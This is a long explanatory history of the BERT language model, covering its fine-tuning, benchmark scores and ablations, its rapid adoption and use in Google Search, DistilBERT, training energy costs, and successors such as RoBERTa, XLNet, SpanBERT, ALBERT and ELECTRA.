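**Multiple choice** runs the model once for each option. In SWAG, a test of everyday reasoning, a system reads a sentence taken from a video caption, such as one about a girl crossing a set of monkey bars, and picks the most plausible of four continuations. BERT processes the sentence four times, each time with a different continuation as text B, which gives four vectors C₁ to C₄. One new vector V scores them:

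Pᵢ = exp(V · Cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(V · Cⱼ)

Fine-tuning BERT takes two to four passes through the labelled data, at a learning rate between a fifth and a half of the one used in pretraining. It does not need the gradual unfreezing or separate learning rates for each layer that ULMFiT uses. According to Google's notes, fine-tuning BERT large on SQuAD takes about half an hour on a single Cloud TPU, and fine-tuning BERT base on a small paraphrase task takes a few minutes on an ordinary GPU.

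### The scores

The table below gives hidden test set results for eight of GLUE's nine tasks. The column for earlier systems lists the best result on each task before GPT. Depending on the task, the scores are accuracies, F1 scores or correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Training examples | Earlier systems | GPT | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (MNLI) | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
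| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 363,000 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| Does a sentence contain the answer? (QNLI) | 108,000 | 82.3 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 5,700 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 3,500 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
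| Entailment (RTE) | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Average | | 74.0 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 81.9 |

BERT base and GPT are nearly the same network apart from the mask, but BERT base scored higher on every task, by 4.4 points on average. BERT large added another 2.3 points. The largest gains were on tasks with few labelled examples. BERT large beat GPT by 15.1 points on grammatical acceptability, where a model has to classify, for instance, "The wagon rumbled down the road" as a normal sentence and "The car honked down the road" as not. It beat GPT by 14.1 points on RTE, where GPT had done worse than an older LSTM system. The gain was 3.6 points on film reviews, where the best scores were already above 90.

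The official GLUE average, which includes all nine tasks, was 80.4 for BERT large in the first version of the paper and 80.5 in the final one, compared with 72.8 for GPT. The gap is slightly larger than the one in the table because it includes the ninth task, WNLI, the small set of pronoun puzzles. Every system submitted until then had scored below 65.1% on WNLI, the score from always giving the most common answer. Devlin and colleagues submitted that answer for every puzzle and left the task out of their comparison to be fair to GPT.

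Because fine-tuning BERT large on small datasets sometimes failed completely, the team ran it several times and kept the version that did best on the development set, the labelled examples set aside for such choices. They submitted each model to the GLUE server only once, so the test scores are not the best of many attempts.

On SQuAD, an ensemble of seven BERT large models reached an F1 of 93.2, while the best earlier ensemble had 91.7. A single BERT large scored 91.8, against 90.1 for the best earlier single model. Both BERT systems also trained on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, which added only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Human performance was 91.2 on the leaderboard but 86.8 in the original SQuAD paper, so BERT's margin over people depends on which estimate is used.

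The gain on SWAG was much larger. BERT large chose the right continuation in 86.3% of cases, compared with 59.2% for the best published baseline, an LSTM system with ELMo vectors. Google's notes list GPT at 75.0%. An expert had scored 85.0%, and the combined answers of five people had scored 88.0%, but both figures come from only 100 examples, too few to tell whether BERT matched people. Researchers soon began studying what human-level scores show about understanding.

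BERT's smallest gain was in named entity recognition (finding names in text). On the CoNLL-2003 test set, BERT large had an F1 of 92.8 and BERT base 92.4, compared with 92.2 for ELMo and 92.6 for the best earlier system. A gain of 0.2 points is not much evidence for a new method, although BERT achieved it with a simpler output layer.

### What bidirectional training added

Devlin and colleagues called bidirectional training the most important new part of BERT. To test this, they pretrained variants of BERT base on the same text with the same settings, then fine-tuned them the same way. One left out next-sentence prediction. Another also replaced masked-word prediction with left-to-right prediction, as in GPT, and kept the left-to-right attention mask during fine-tuning because removing it always lowered the scores. A third added a bidirectional LSTM on top of the left-to-right model for fine-tuning.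 All scores are from the development sets.

| Variant | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| No next-sentence task | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left-to-right, no next-sentence task | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| The same, with an LSTM on top | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

The second and third rows differ only in training direction. Training left to right lowered the score by 10.1 points on SQuAD but only 1.8 on MNLI and about half a point on QNLI and film reviews. The drop was largest on SQuAD because, in a left-to-right model, the vector for a word in the passage contains nothing about the words after it, which are often needed to judge whether an answer starts there. The LSTM supplied some of that context and recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points.

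Classification depends much less on direction, because the model can read the whole input before it makes its one prediction. The exception is the 9.0-point drop on MRPC. Devlin's team could not explain it but found it repeatedly, with different settings and many random restarts. Google's notes report accuracies of 84% to 88% when the same BERT base checkpoint is fine-tuned several times on this small dataset, so such variation alone cannot explain the drop.

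*BART* (2019), which describes a model with both an encoder and a decoder, made a similar comparison. It notes that differences in data, computing resources, architecture and fine-tuning had made it hard to compare pretraining tasks fairly, and it reports results for models trained on several tasks. Masked language modelling reached 90.0 on SQuAD and 83.5 on MNLI, compared with 76.7 and 80.1 for left-to-right prediction, according to the scores reprinted in *Literature review on vulnerability detection using NLP technology* (2021). The gaps of 13.3 and 3.4 points are somewhat larger than those in the BERT paper, but direction again matters far more for marking answers than for classifying sentence pairs. The left-to-right model, however, had the lower perplexity when writing long answers.

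Next-sentence prediction seemed to help mainly on QNLI, where removing it lowered the score by 3.5 points. On MNLI and SQuAD, removing it lowered the score by only about half a point. Half-point differences may not hold up when pretraining is repeated, and the paper reports only one figure for each variant.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) measured how much results vary between runs by pretraining BERT base 25 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training text. After fine-tuning on MNLI, two of these models gave the same answer on 90.1% of the examples on average, compared with 93.6% for two copies of the same pretrained model fine-tuned separately. The original BERT checkpoint did better than all 25 new models on duplicate questions and worse than all 25 on SQuAD. Some of that gap may come from differences in training, since the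 original text was no longer available and Sellam's team used long sequences from the start. Still, one run of each variant is not enough to judge a difference of half a point.

### What the comparison with GPT leaves open

GPT and BERT differed in more than the pretraining task. Devlin and colleagues list four other differences:

- GPT trained on 800 million words and BERT on 3.3 billion, about four times as many.
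- Both trained for a million steps, but BERT's batches were four times as large.
- GPT met the separator and classification tokens only in fine-tuning, while BERT learned them, along with the segment embeddings, during pretraining.
- GPT used one learning rate for every task, and BERT used the rate that did best on each task's development set.

Any of these four advantages could explain part of BERT's lead, and the published scores of the two models aren't enough to separate their effects. The left-to-right variant of BERT base had the same four advantages but did worse than the version with masking on every task, so the pretraining task also made a difference.

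The left-to-right variant scored 82.1% on the MNLI development set, and GPT had scored 82.1% on the test set with a quarter of the text. This suggests that the additional text did little for a left-to-right model. On paraphrases, the variant scored 77.5 and GPT 82.3, but the first is an accuracy and the second an F1 score, so they are not directly comparable. Either the text and the batch size mattered little here, or Devlin's team did not tune its left-to-right model as well as OpenAI had tuned GPT. The variant used BERT's settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

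The experiment also covers only the smaller model and five tasks. It does not show how masking would have performed if trained only on the books GPT used, or whether the difference between the two pretraining tasks grows or shrinks in larger models. The evidence that BERT's lead over GPT came mostly from the new pretraining tasks, and not from more text, is good on SQuAD and weaker on classification.

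### Masking variants, size and longer training

Devlin and colleagues also varied the 80/10/10 mixture. They measured MNLI accuracy, and they measured name-tagging F1 both after fine-tuning and with frozen vectors from BERT's top four layers.

| What stands at the chosen positions | Names, frozen | Names, fine-tuned | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token 80%, original word 10%, random word 10% (BERT's recipe) | 94.9 | 95.4 | 84.2 |
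| Mask token 80%, original word 20% | 94.7 | 95.2 | 84.4 |
| Mask token 80%, random word 20% | 94.6 | 95.2 | 84.1 |
| Random word 80%, original word 20% | 94.6 | 94.8 | 83.7 |
| Random word always | 94.6 | 94.9 | 83.6 |
| Mask token always | 94.0 | 94.9 | 84.3 |

The choice of mixture mattered most with frozen vectors, where using only the mask token lowered the score by 0.9 points. This fits the reason for the mixture, because a frozen model cannot adjust to inputs without mask tokens. After fine-tuning, the choice hardly mattered. Devlin and colleagues describe the version with only random words as much worse than theirs, but the differences are between 0.3 and 0.6 points. The standard recipe's own score on name tagging varied by 1 point within the paper, from 95.4 here to 96.4 elsewhere.

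Model size had a clearer effect. The team trained six sizes in the same way and averaged the accuracy over five fine-tuning runs. The weight counts in the table are calculated as for BERT base.

| Layers | Width | Heads | Weights (millions) | Perplexity | MNLI | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 12 | 45 | 5.84 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 88.4 |
| 6 | 768 | 3 | 66 | 5.24 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 90.7 |
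| 6 | 768 | 12 | 66 | 4.68 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 91.3 |
| 12 | 768 | 12 | 109 | 3.99 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 16 | 183 | 3.54 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 334 | 3.23 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 |

Every step up in size improved every score, even on MRPC with its 3,600 labelled examples. One would normally expect a network with hundreds of millions of weights to memorise such a small dataset. Devlin and colleagues concluded that very large models help on very small tasks if they are pretrained enough. Single steps on MRPC, such as the 0.2 points between the fourth and fifth rows, are too small to mean much, but the trend across all six models is convincing. Going from 3 heads to 12 in the six-layer model raised MNLI accuracy by 1.3 points without adding weights.

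Longer training helped too. Masked language modelling converged slightly more slowly than left-to-right prediction, as one would expect with only 15% of the tokens to predict, but it gave better MNLI accuracy almost from the start. BERT base gained nearly another point on MNLI between 500,000 and 1,000,000 steps, and training the original design for longer could still improve it. Sellam and colleagues trained all 25 of their models for 2,000,000 steps and compared five of them with their own checkpoints from the halfway point. Average accuracy on MNLI rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. RTE rose from 64.4% to 65.5%, which could be, and MRPC did not change.

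## 2018–2020: why BERT spread so quickly

Google released BERT's code and pretrained weights on GitHub at the end of October 2018. On 1 November the project topped GitHub's list of trending projects, according to Star History's *google-research/bert* page. It has appeared on that list on 212 days, and by October 2026 about 40,000 users had bookmarked it.

By 5 November, researchers at Hugging Face, a New York start-up, had rewritten the model in PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow, the framework Google's code used. Google confirmed in its notes that the new version could load the published weights and reproduce the paper's results. Competitors on the leaderboards also adopted BERT. In their table of GLUE scores, Devlin and colleagues left out entries that already used BERT as a component.

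Papers on BERT began to appear around January 2019. Towards Data Science's *2019: The Year of BERT* (2019) collected 169 BERT-related papers from that year and guessed there might be twice as many. The first applied BERT to tasks such as summarising texts and finding documents. From April, many examined what its layers had learned, and from about September several tried to make it smaller. By the end of the year, more than 3,100 papers had cited the original BERT paper, though many probably only mention it.

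Hugging Face's port grew into a library that gives many models the same interface. *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes each model as a tokenizer, a Transformer and a "head", the output layer for one task. A user can keep the first two and replace the head. By mid-2020 users had uploaded 2,097 models to the library's public collection, and over 400 outside contributors had worked on the code. Loading a model took two lines of code. Plotly, a company that makes data dashboards, found a summarisation model in the collection and put it into use without any machine-learning expertise.

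### BERT in Google Search

Google began using BERT in Search in October 2019, which Fortune (2019) described as BERT's first use in a mainstream Google product. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* gives the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa" as an example. The old system missed the importance of "to" and returned pages for US citizens travelling to Brazil. With BERT, the results were about Brazilians travelling to the United States.

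Some results got worse. For "what state is south of Nebraska", the new system returned a page about a place in Florida called South Nebraska, while the old one had returned Wikipedia's article on the state. Google could not tell Fortune which kinds of search would get worse.

At first, Google expected BERT to improve its understanding of one in ten English searches in the United States. It extended BERT to more than 70 languages in December 2019 (Search Engine Land, 2020), and in October 2020 it said it was using BERT in almost every English query (Google, 2020). This doesn't mean BERT's benefit grew tenfold, because the later figure includes every search in which BERT plays any part, not just those it was expected to improve.

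Google's later article *How AI powers great search results* explains that BERT, alongside several other systems, helps both to find candidate pages and to rank them. Google didn't report in any of these announcements how much the results improved. But it had its own reasons to test the change carefully, so its decision to use BERT in search is evidence of the model's usefulness that doesn't depend on GLUE or SQuAD.

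### Versions for other languages and subjects

Google's first BERT models covered only English. On 3 November 2018 Google added a Chinese model, which treats each Chinese character as a token, and a multilingual model for 102 languages. On 23 November it released an improved multilingual version that added Thai and Mongolian. This version keeps capital letters and accents, which the first had removed, and Google recommended it especially for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. All 104 languages share one set of weights, so what the model learns from one language can help with another. Google relied on this kind of transfer from English when it extended BERT to search results in Korean, Hindi and Portuguese.

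Other groups made models for a single language or field. BioBERT started from Google's weights and continued masked-word training on biomedical papers, which saves computation but keeps BERT's original vocabulary. SciBERT, from the Allen Institute for AI, started from random weights and used a new vocabulary built from scientific papers, which splits technical terms into fewer pieces. The French models CamemBERT and FlauBERT also trained from scratch. Wolf and colleagues report that the Allen Institute shared SciBERT through Hugging Face's model collection and promoted it in a contest on COVID-19 research.

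### Distillation: a smaller copy of BERT

A search engine or a phone has to run its model every time someone uses it, so the model's size still matters after training. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) at Hugging Face made a smaller model by distillation, which trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output of a larger one, the teacher.

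Suppose the hidden word is the last one in "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful …". Ordinary masked language modelling rewards the student only for the word in the original text. The teacher, BERT base, gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to "future", "story" and "world". These probabilities tell the student which other words would also fit. If t is the teacher's probability for each token in the vocabulary and s the student's, the distillation loss is:

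L = −Σᵢ tᵢ log sᵢ

A trained teacher often gives one token nearly all the probability, which hides the differences among the rest. Both models therefore divide their raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when T is 1, but 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 when T is 2. After training, T returns to 1.

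DistilBERT has half as many layers as its teacher, BERT base, and no segment embeddings. Its initial weights were copied from every second layer of the teacher. Its training loss combines the distillation loss, the usual masked-word loss and a term that pushes its internal vectors to point in the same direction as the teacher's. Training took about 90 hours on eight GPUs.

| | BERT base | DistilBERT |
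|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 6 |
| Weights (millions) | 110 | 66 |
| Time for one test set on an ordinary processor (s) | 668 | 410 |
| GLUE average, development sets | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 69.3 | 59.9 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 88.5 | 85.8 |

DistilBERT is about 1.6 times as fast as BERT and has 40% fewer weights. Sanh and colleagues describe it as keeping 97% of BERT's performance, which is the ratio of the two models' GLUE averages. That figure is generous, because a system built on ELMo already scored 68.7, and DistilBERT keeps about three quarters of BERT's gain over that system. The loss relative to BERT ranges from less than a point on film reviews to more than nine points on RTE.

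The student's starting weights mattered most. Starting from random weights lowered the GLUE average by 3.7 points, and removing the distillation loss lowered it by 3.0. Removing the masked-word loss lowered it by only 0.3, so the student learned mainly from the teacher.

Google released 24 smaller BERT models in March 2020. The smallest, with two layers and a width of 128, averaged 64.2 on GLUE's test sets. Google recommends these models mainly as students that learn a task from labels produced by a larger model.

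### Which explanations hold up

BERT replaced many specialised designs with one and set new records on eleven tasks. A team that had used BERT to classify reviews could reuse nearly all its code to answer questions. GPT had offered the same convenience, but left-to-right models did badly at marking answers in a passage. BERT was the first model of this reusable kind to do well at both classifying text and marking answers.

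BERT also took little computation to adapt. Pretraining BERT large took 1,536 hours of Cloud TPU time, while fine-tuning took at most one hour for any result in the paper, or a few hours on a GPU. This made the method practical for people who could not afford pretraining. However, most of BERT large's results could not be reproduced on GPUs with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory, because a large enough batch would not fit.

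BERT's spread also depended on Google's release of the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. *2019: The Year of BERT* doubts that the model would have been nearly as popular without this openness. Without the weights, Hugging Face could not have published a working port within days. However, the teams behind ELMo and GPT had also released their weights, so this cannot explain why BERT overtook those models.

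Shared leaderboards made BERT's advantage easy to see. GLUE and SQuAD scored every system the same way against hidden test answers, so readers didn't have to trust Google's own evaluation. It is hard to tell how much this helped, because a model with such large gains would have attracted attention anyway.

BERT also suited the hardware of the time, as the original Transformer had. By August 2019, the chip maker NVIDIA had trained BERT large in 47 minutes on 1,472 GPUs. AIwire's *Talk to Me* (2019) reported that NVIDIA's system could also run the trained model in just over 2 milliseconds, fast enough for a live conversation. GPT had the same advantage, so hardware does little to explain why BERT in particular spread.

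GPT, released a few months earlier, had all these advantages except BERT's higher accuracy. Most likely, low cost and free weights let people adopt BERT quickly, and its scores gave them a reason to choose it.

### Energy and money

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) estimated the energy used and carbon emitted in training the language models of the time. The researchers trained each model for up to a day, measured the power its processors drew, and multiplied by the full training time its developers had reported. They then added 58% for cooling and other overheads and converted the total to emissions using the average emissions per unit of US electricity.

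By this method, training BERT base on 64 GPUs for 79 hours used 1,507 kilowatt-hours and emitted 1,438 pounds (about 650 kg) of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly one passenger's share of the emissions from a flight across the United States. Renting the GPUs would have cost between $3,751 and $12,571.

The TPU estimate of $2,074 to $6,912 is probably four times too high, because it applies an hourly price to each of the 16 chips when that price covered a unit of four. The GPU estimate was soon out of date. A few months later, NVIDIA trained BERT large, which has three times as many weights as BERT base, on 16 GPUs in under three days, less than a quarter of the GPU time in the estimate.

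The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Strubell and colleagues counted 4,789 training jobs over six months for one of their own earlier models. Renting the computing for all of them would have cost $103,000 to $350,000, compared with $52 to $175 for a single run. They had no such records for BERT, so developing it must have cost more than their estimate for training it, by an unknown amount.

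"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" (2019) estimated that an automated search through many variants of the Transformer emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. This famous figure is not for BERT, and is 435 times the paper's estimate for BERT base.

That estimate was also wrong. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues explained the error in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Most of them worked at Google, which had run the search. The search had tested its candidates on a small substitute task, but Strubell's team had assumed full-size training. The estimate was therefore 18.7 times too high for an average organisation and 88 times too high for Google's efficient data centres, where the search emitted 3.2 tonnes. Using the resulting design to train a single later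 chatbot, Meena, saved about 15 times as much as the search had emitted.

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson et al., 2022) predicted that training emissions would fall over the decade if everyone adopted efficient models, chips and data centres. As evidence, it reported that machine learning had stayed between 10% and 15% of Google's energy use from 2019 to 2021. But Google's total energy use rose from 12.2 to 15.4 terawatt-hours between 2019 and 2020, so a constant share would still mean that machine learning used more energy.

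Emissions from training have since risen despite efficiency measures, according to *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025). In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, including Strubell, point out that people had misread the five-car figure as the emissions from training any AI model. Yet large models now exceed it. Google reported 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, about 4 times the old estimate, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, about 40 times.

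*Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that developers disclose an environmental footprint for fewer than 0.2% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face. Using a model can have a larger footprint than training it, so BERT's use in almost every English search is a larger concern than its four days of pretraining. Distillation directly reduces the footprint of using a model.

### Who could afford to pretrain

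Strubell and colleagues also objected that most of the best models came from companies, because universities could not pay for the computing. They feared that researchers with good ideas would have to work on other problems, and that funding would go to groups that were already rich. They proposed that governments build shared computing centres, and estimated that buying the machines for their own six-month project would have cost $145,000, about half the price of renting them on demand.

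Devlin and Chang had expected that most researchers would never need to pretrain a model. Free weights addressed the complaint about cost, but users still depended on Google's choice of text, vocabulary and length limit. The variants for French and scientific text show that some outside groups could make different choices.

Pretraining also became more affordable. *Multi-node Bert-pretraining* (2020) describes pretraining BERT in 12 days on university hardware. But the best scores soon required much more computing power. RoBERTa, a retrained BERT that Facebook released in 2019, used 1,024 GPUs for a day. That is about 34 times the GPU time needed for DistilBERT, which had the advantage of learning from a BERT model that Google had already trained.

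### Competing for scores

Leaderboards show scores without the cost of achieving them. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search whose emissions they compared to the lifetime emissions of five cars used at least $150,000 of computing time. It produced a translation system that gained 0.1 BLEU, no more than the variation between repeated runs in Domhan's experiments. Strubell and colleagues asked researchers to publish training times and how strongly results depend on tuning, so that readers could judge whether a gain was worth the expense. By mid-2019 the best systems had also passed GLUE's estimate of human performance, so further small gains were less informative.

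Patterson and colleagues agreed with much of this despite correcting the estimate. They wanted reviewers to consider efficiency as well as accuracy, and they were working with the organisers of MLPerf, an industry speed benchmark, to add energy use to its measurements. Two of the field's conferences, EACL and NAACL, opened tracks for "Efficient and Green" research in 2021.

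## 2019–2026: better ways to train on masked text

Devlin and colleagues had compared several versions of BERT's training tasks but had not tested other choices, such as the batch size and the amount of text. At Facebook, Liu, Ott and colleagues tested these choices one at a time in *RoBERTa* (2019). They kept BERT's network and its masked-word task, and concluded that Google had stopped training BERT far too early.

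### What BERT's recipe was missing

Google's script chose the hidden tokens before training. It made ten copies of the text, each with different tokens hidden, so BERT trained on each copy four times over 40 passes. Liu's team instead chose new tokens to hide every time a sequence came up. On BERT base, this raised F1 on SQuAD 2.0, the version with unanswerable questions, from 78.3 to 78.7, and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 84.0%. Both changes are small, but fresh masks matter more in longer training, where fixed copies would repeat more often.

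Liu and colleagues then removed next-sentence prediction and filled each input with continuous text from one document. MNLI accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.7% and the SQuAD 2.0 score from 78.7 to 79.7. Devlin and colleagues had found that removing the task lowered scores. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because Devlin's team dropped only the loss and kept the two-part inputs, so half of the sequences still joined two unrelated passages.

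Larger batches helped slightly. Training on 2,000 sequences at a time for 125,000 steps takes about as much computation as training on 256 for a million steps, but it lowered perplexity from 3.99 to 3.68 and raised MNLI accuracy from 84.7% to 85.2%. Batches of 8,000 did no better than the original on MNLI, but the team used them anyway because large batches are easy to spread over many GPUs.

The largest gains came from training the large model for longer. The RoBERTa token counts in the table are the number of steps times 8,192 sequences of 512 tokens each.

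| Model | Text (GB) | Tokens processed (billions) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | Film reviews (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 13 | 131 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 16 | 420 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 160 | 420 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, 300,000 steps | 160 | 1,260 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa, 500,000 steps | 160 | 2,100 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

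The first RoBERTa model scored 5.5 points higher than BERT on SQuAD 2.0 after training on essentially the same text. It also processed three times as many tokens, so its better settings account for only part of the gain. Training on ten times as much text added 0.4 points, and training five times as long added another 1.7. The extra text was more varied, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

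In July 2019 an ensemble of RoBERTa models scored 88.5 on the GLUE leaderboard, where BERT large had scored 80.5 the year before. RoBERTa's training task was nearly the same as BERT's, which made it harder to attribute other teams' reported gains to their new training tasks.

### Predicting words in a shuffled order

*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019), released a month before RoBERTa, was the most prominent of these rivals. It criticized BERT for predicting each hidden token independently of the others. If "New" and "York" are both hidden in "New York is a city", BERT cannot use "New" to predict "York". A left-to-right model can, but it has context only from the left.

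XLNet draws a random order of prediction for every sequence, for instance "is", "a", "city", "New", "York", and predicts each token from those that come earlier in that order. For the two words of the name, the training objectives are:

BERT: log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city)

XLNet: log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | New, is a city)

The tokens keep their normal positions in the sentence, and only the attention mask changes with the prediction order. Over many random orders, the model learns to predict each token from the tokens on both sides.

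XLNet computes two vectors for each position so that the model can't see a token while predicting it. The first includes the token, so later predictions can use it. The second contains only the position and the context, and the model predicts the token from it. Fine-tuning needs only the first. Predicting every token made training converge slowly, so XLNet predicts only about the last sixth of each order, roughly the same share as BERT.

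Trained on the same text and with the same settings as BERT large, XLNet raised accuracy on MNLI from 87.3% to 88.4% and on RTE, the small entailment task, from 74.0% to 81.2%. It also raised the SQuAD 2.0 score from 85.5 to 87.8. The BERT scores are the best of three versions, which makes the comparison fairer than one with the original model alone.

However, XLNet also uses a different network, Transformer-XL, which stores vectors from the preceding stretch of text and represents positions as relative distances. In Yang and colleagues' tests of base-sized models on SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored 76.3, Transformer-XL with ordinary masked-word training scored 79.6, and XLNet scored 81.3. The new network therefore explains about two thirds of the gain on SQuAD 2.0, but only about a third of the 1.5-point gain on MNLI. Liu's retuned BERT base reached 79.7 on SQuAD 2.0 without the new network or XLNet's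 training method.

### Hiding whole phrases

If BERT hides only "Denver" in "Denver Broncos", the word "Broncos" makes the answer easy to guess. *SpanBERT* (Joshi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) hides runs of whole words instead. It picks the length of each run at random, up to ten words, with short lengths more likely and an average of 3.8, and repeats this until it has hidden 15% of the tokens. T5 and BART, which have both an encoder and a decoder, also train on text with missing spans.

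SpanBERT has a second task, which is to predict each hidden token from the two visible tokens on either side of the span. For a span from position s to position e, the vector used to predict token i is:

yᵢ = f(xₛ₋₁, xₑ₊₁, pᵢ₋ₛ₊₁)

Here f is a small feed-forward network, the two x vectors are the encoder's outputs just outside the span, and p marks the token's position within the span. The total loss is the ordinary masked-word loss plus the loss for these span predictions. The span predictions encourage the encoder to store a phrase's content in the vectors at its edges. This suits question answering, where a system locates an answer by predicting its first and last tokens.

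On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, Google's BERT large scored 83.3 and SpanBERT scored 88.7. Better tuning of BERT accounted for 2.6 of the 5.4 points, using one continuous text per input for 0.7, and the span tasks for the remaining 2.1. SpanBERT also set a record of 79.6, up from 73.0, on a test of finding phrases that refer to the same thing. It beat the better-tuned BERT by 3.3 points at classifying the relation between two named entities, but 2.6 of those points came from continuous text. Pretraining SpanBERT took 15 days on 32 GPUs.

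### Sharing weights between layers

*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reduced the number of weights in BERT in two ways. BERT large has 24 layers with about 12.6 million attention and feed-forward weights each. ALBERT large has one set of these weights and applies it 24 times. ALBERT also stores each token's embedding as 128 numbers and uses a second matrix to widen it to the 1,024 that the layers need. For a vocabulary of 30,000, this cuts the embedding weights from 30.7 million to 4.0 million. Together, the two changes reduce the total from 334 million weights to 18 million.

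ALBERT large still computes all 24 layers, so it trains only about 1.7 times as fast as BERT large. The best-scoring version is much wider, with 4,096 numbers per token. It has 12 layers and 235 million weights, about 70% as many as BERT large, but takes about three times as long to process the same text. It beat BERT large by 3.1 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 8.4 on RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in Chinese schools. Sharing weights saves memory, which helps a model fit on a small device, but does little to reduce computation.

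ALBERT also replaced next-sentence prediction with a harder task, deciding whether two passages from the same document are in the right order. Lan and colleagues found that a model trained on BERT's task did no better than chance at the new one. It had learned to check whether two passages were about the same topic, which doesn't show which comes first.

### A training signal from every token

Masked-word training makes predictions for only 15% of the tokens in each sequence. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, designed a task that trains on every token. It uses two encoders, a small generator and a larger discriminator:

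1. A script hides 15% of the tokens. In "She rowed to the bank", it might hide "rowed" and "bank".
2. The generator, trained on ordinary masked words, fills the gaps by sampling from its predictions, for example with "walked" and "bank".
3. The discriminator receives "She walked to the bank" and decides for each token whether it is the original.

Only "walked" counts as a replacement, because the generator guessed "bank" correctly. If D(t) is the probability the discriminator gives to token t being original, the discriminator's loss is the sum of −log D(t) over the original tokens and −log(1 − D(t)) over the replaced ones. The total loss is the generator's masked-word loss plus a constant times the discriminator's loss. After pretraining, only the discriminator is fine-tuned.

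The generator works best at a quarter to half the size of the discriminator, perhaps because a stronger generator makes the discriminator's task too hard. Training the generator to fool the discriminator made the results worse.

With the same network size and computation as BERT base, ELECTRA raised the average GLUE score on the development sets from 82.2 to 85.1. Clark and colleagues then tested which part of the method helped:

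| Training task | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| BERT | 82.2 |
| Generator's words in place of mask tokens, predict the originals at those positions | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA, loss on only the 15% of positions | 82.4 |
| Generator's words, predict the original token at every position | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA, loss on every token | 85.0 |

Almost all of the gain disappeared when the loss covered only 15% of the tokens. Yang's team had argued for XLNet partly because mask tokens don't appear in fine-tuning data, but removing them from pretraining added just 0.2 points in this test.

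The method helps small models most. A version with 14 million weights, trained for four days on one GPU, scored 79.9 on GLUE. A BERT model of the same size, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 75.1, and GPT, with 117 million weights, scored 78.8.

### How much the extra computation bought

Clark's team also estimated the computation each large model used in pretraining, which allows a comparison of the methods on SQuAD 2.0.

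| Model | Weights (millions) | Training operations (× 10²⁰) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 335 | 1.9 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 356 | 6.4 | 87.7 |
| BERT large, retrained by Clark and colleagues | 335 | 7.1 | 87.5 |
| SpanBERT | 335 | 7.1 | 88.7 |
| ELECTRA, 400,000 steps | 335 | 7.1 | 89.6 |
| ELECTRA, 1,750,000 steps | 335 | 31 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa, 500,000 steps | 356 | 32 | 89.4 |
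| XLNet | 360 | 39 | 90.6 |
| ALBERT, largest version | 235 | 310 | 90.2 |

The retrained BERT scored 5.7 points higher than Google's, and replacing its training task with ELECTRA's added another 2.1. When trained with about 17 times BERT's computation, ELECTRA scored 1.2 points higher than RoBERTa. XLNet matched ELECTRA's score with about a quarter more computation, and ALBERT scored slightly lower than ELECTRA with ten times the computation.

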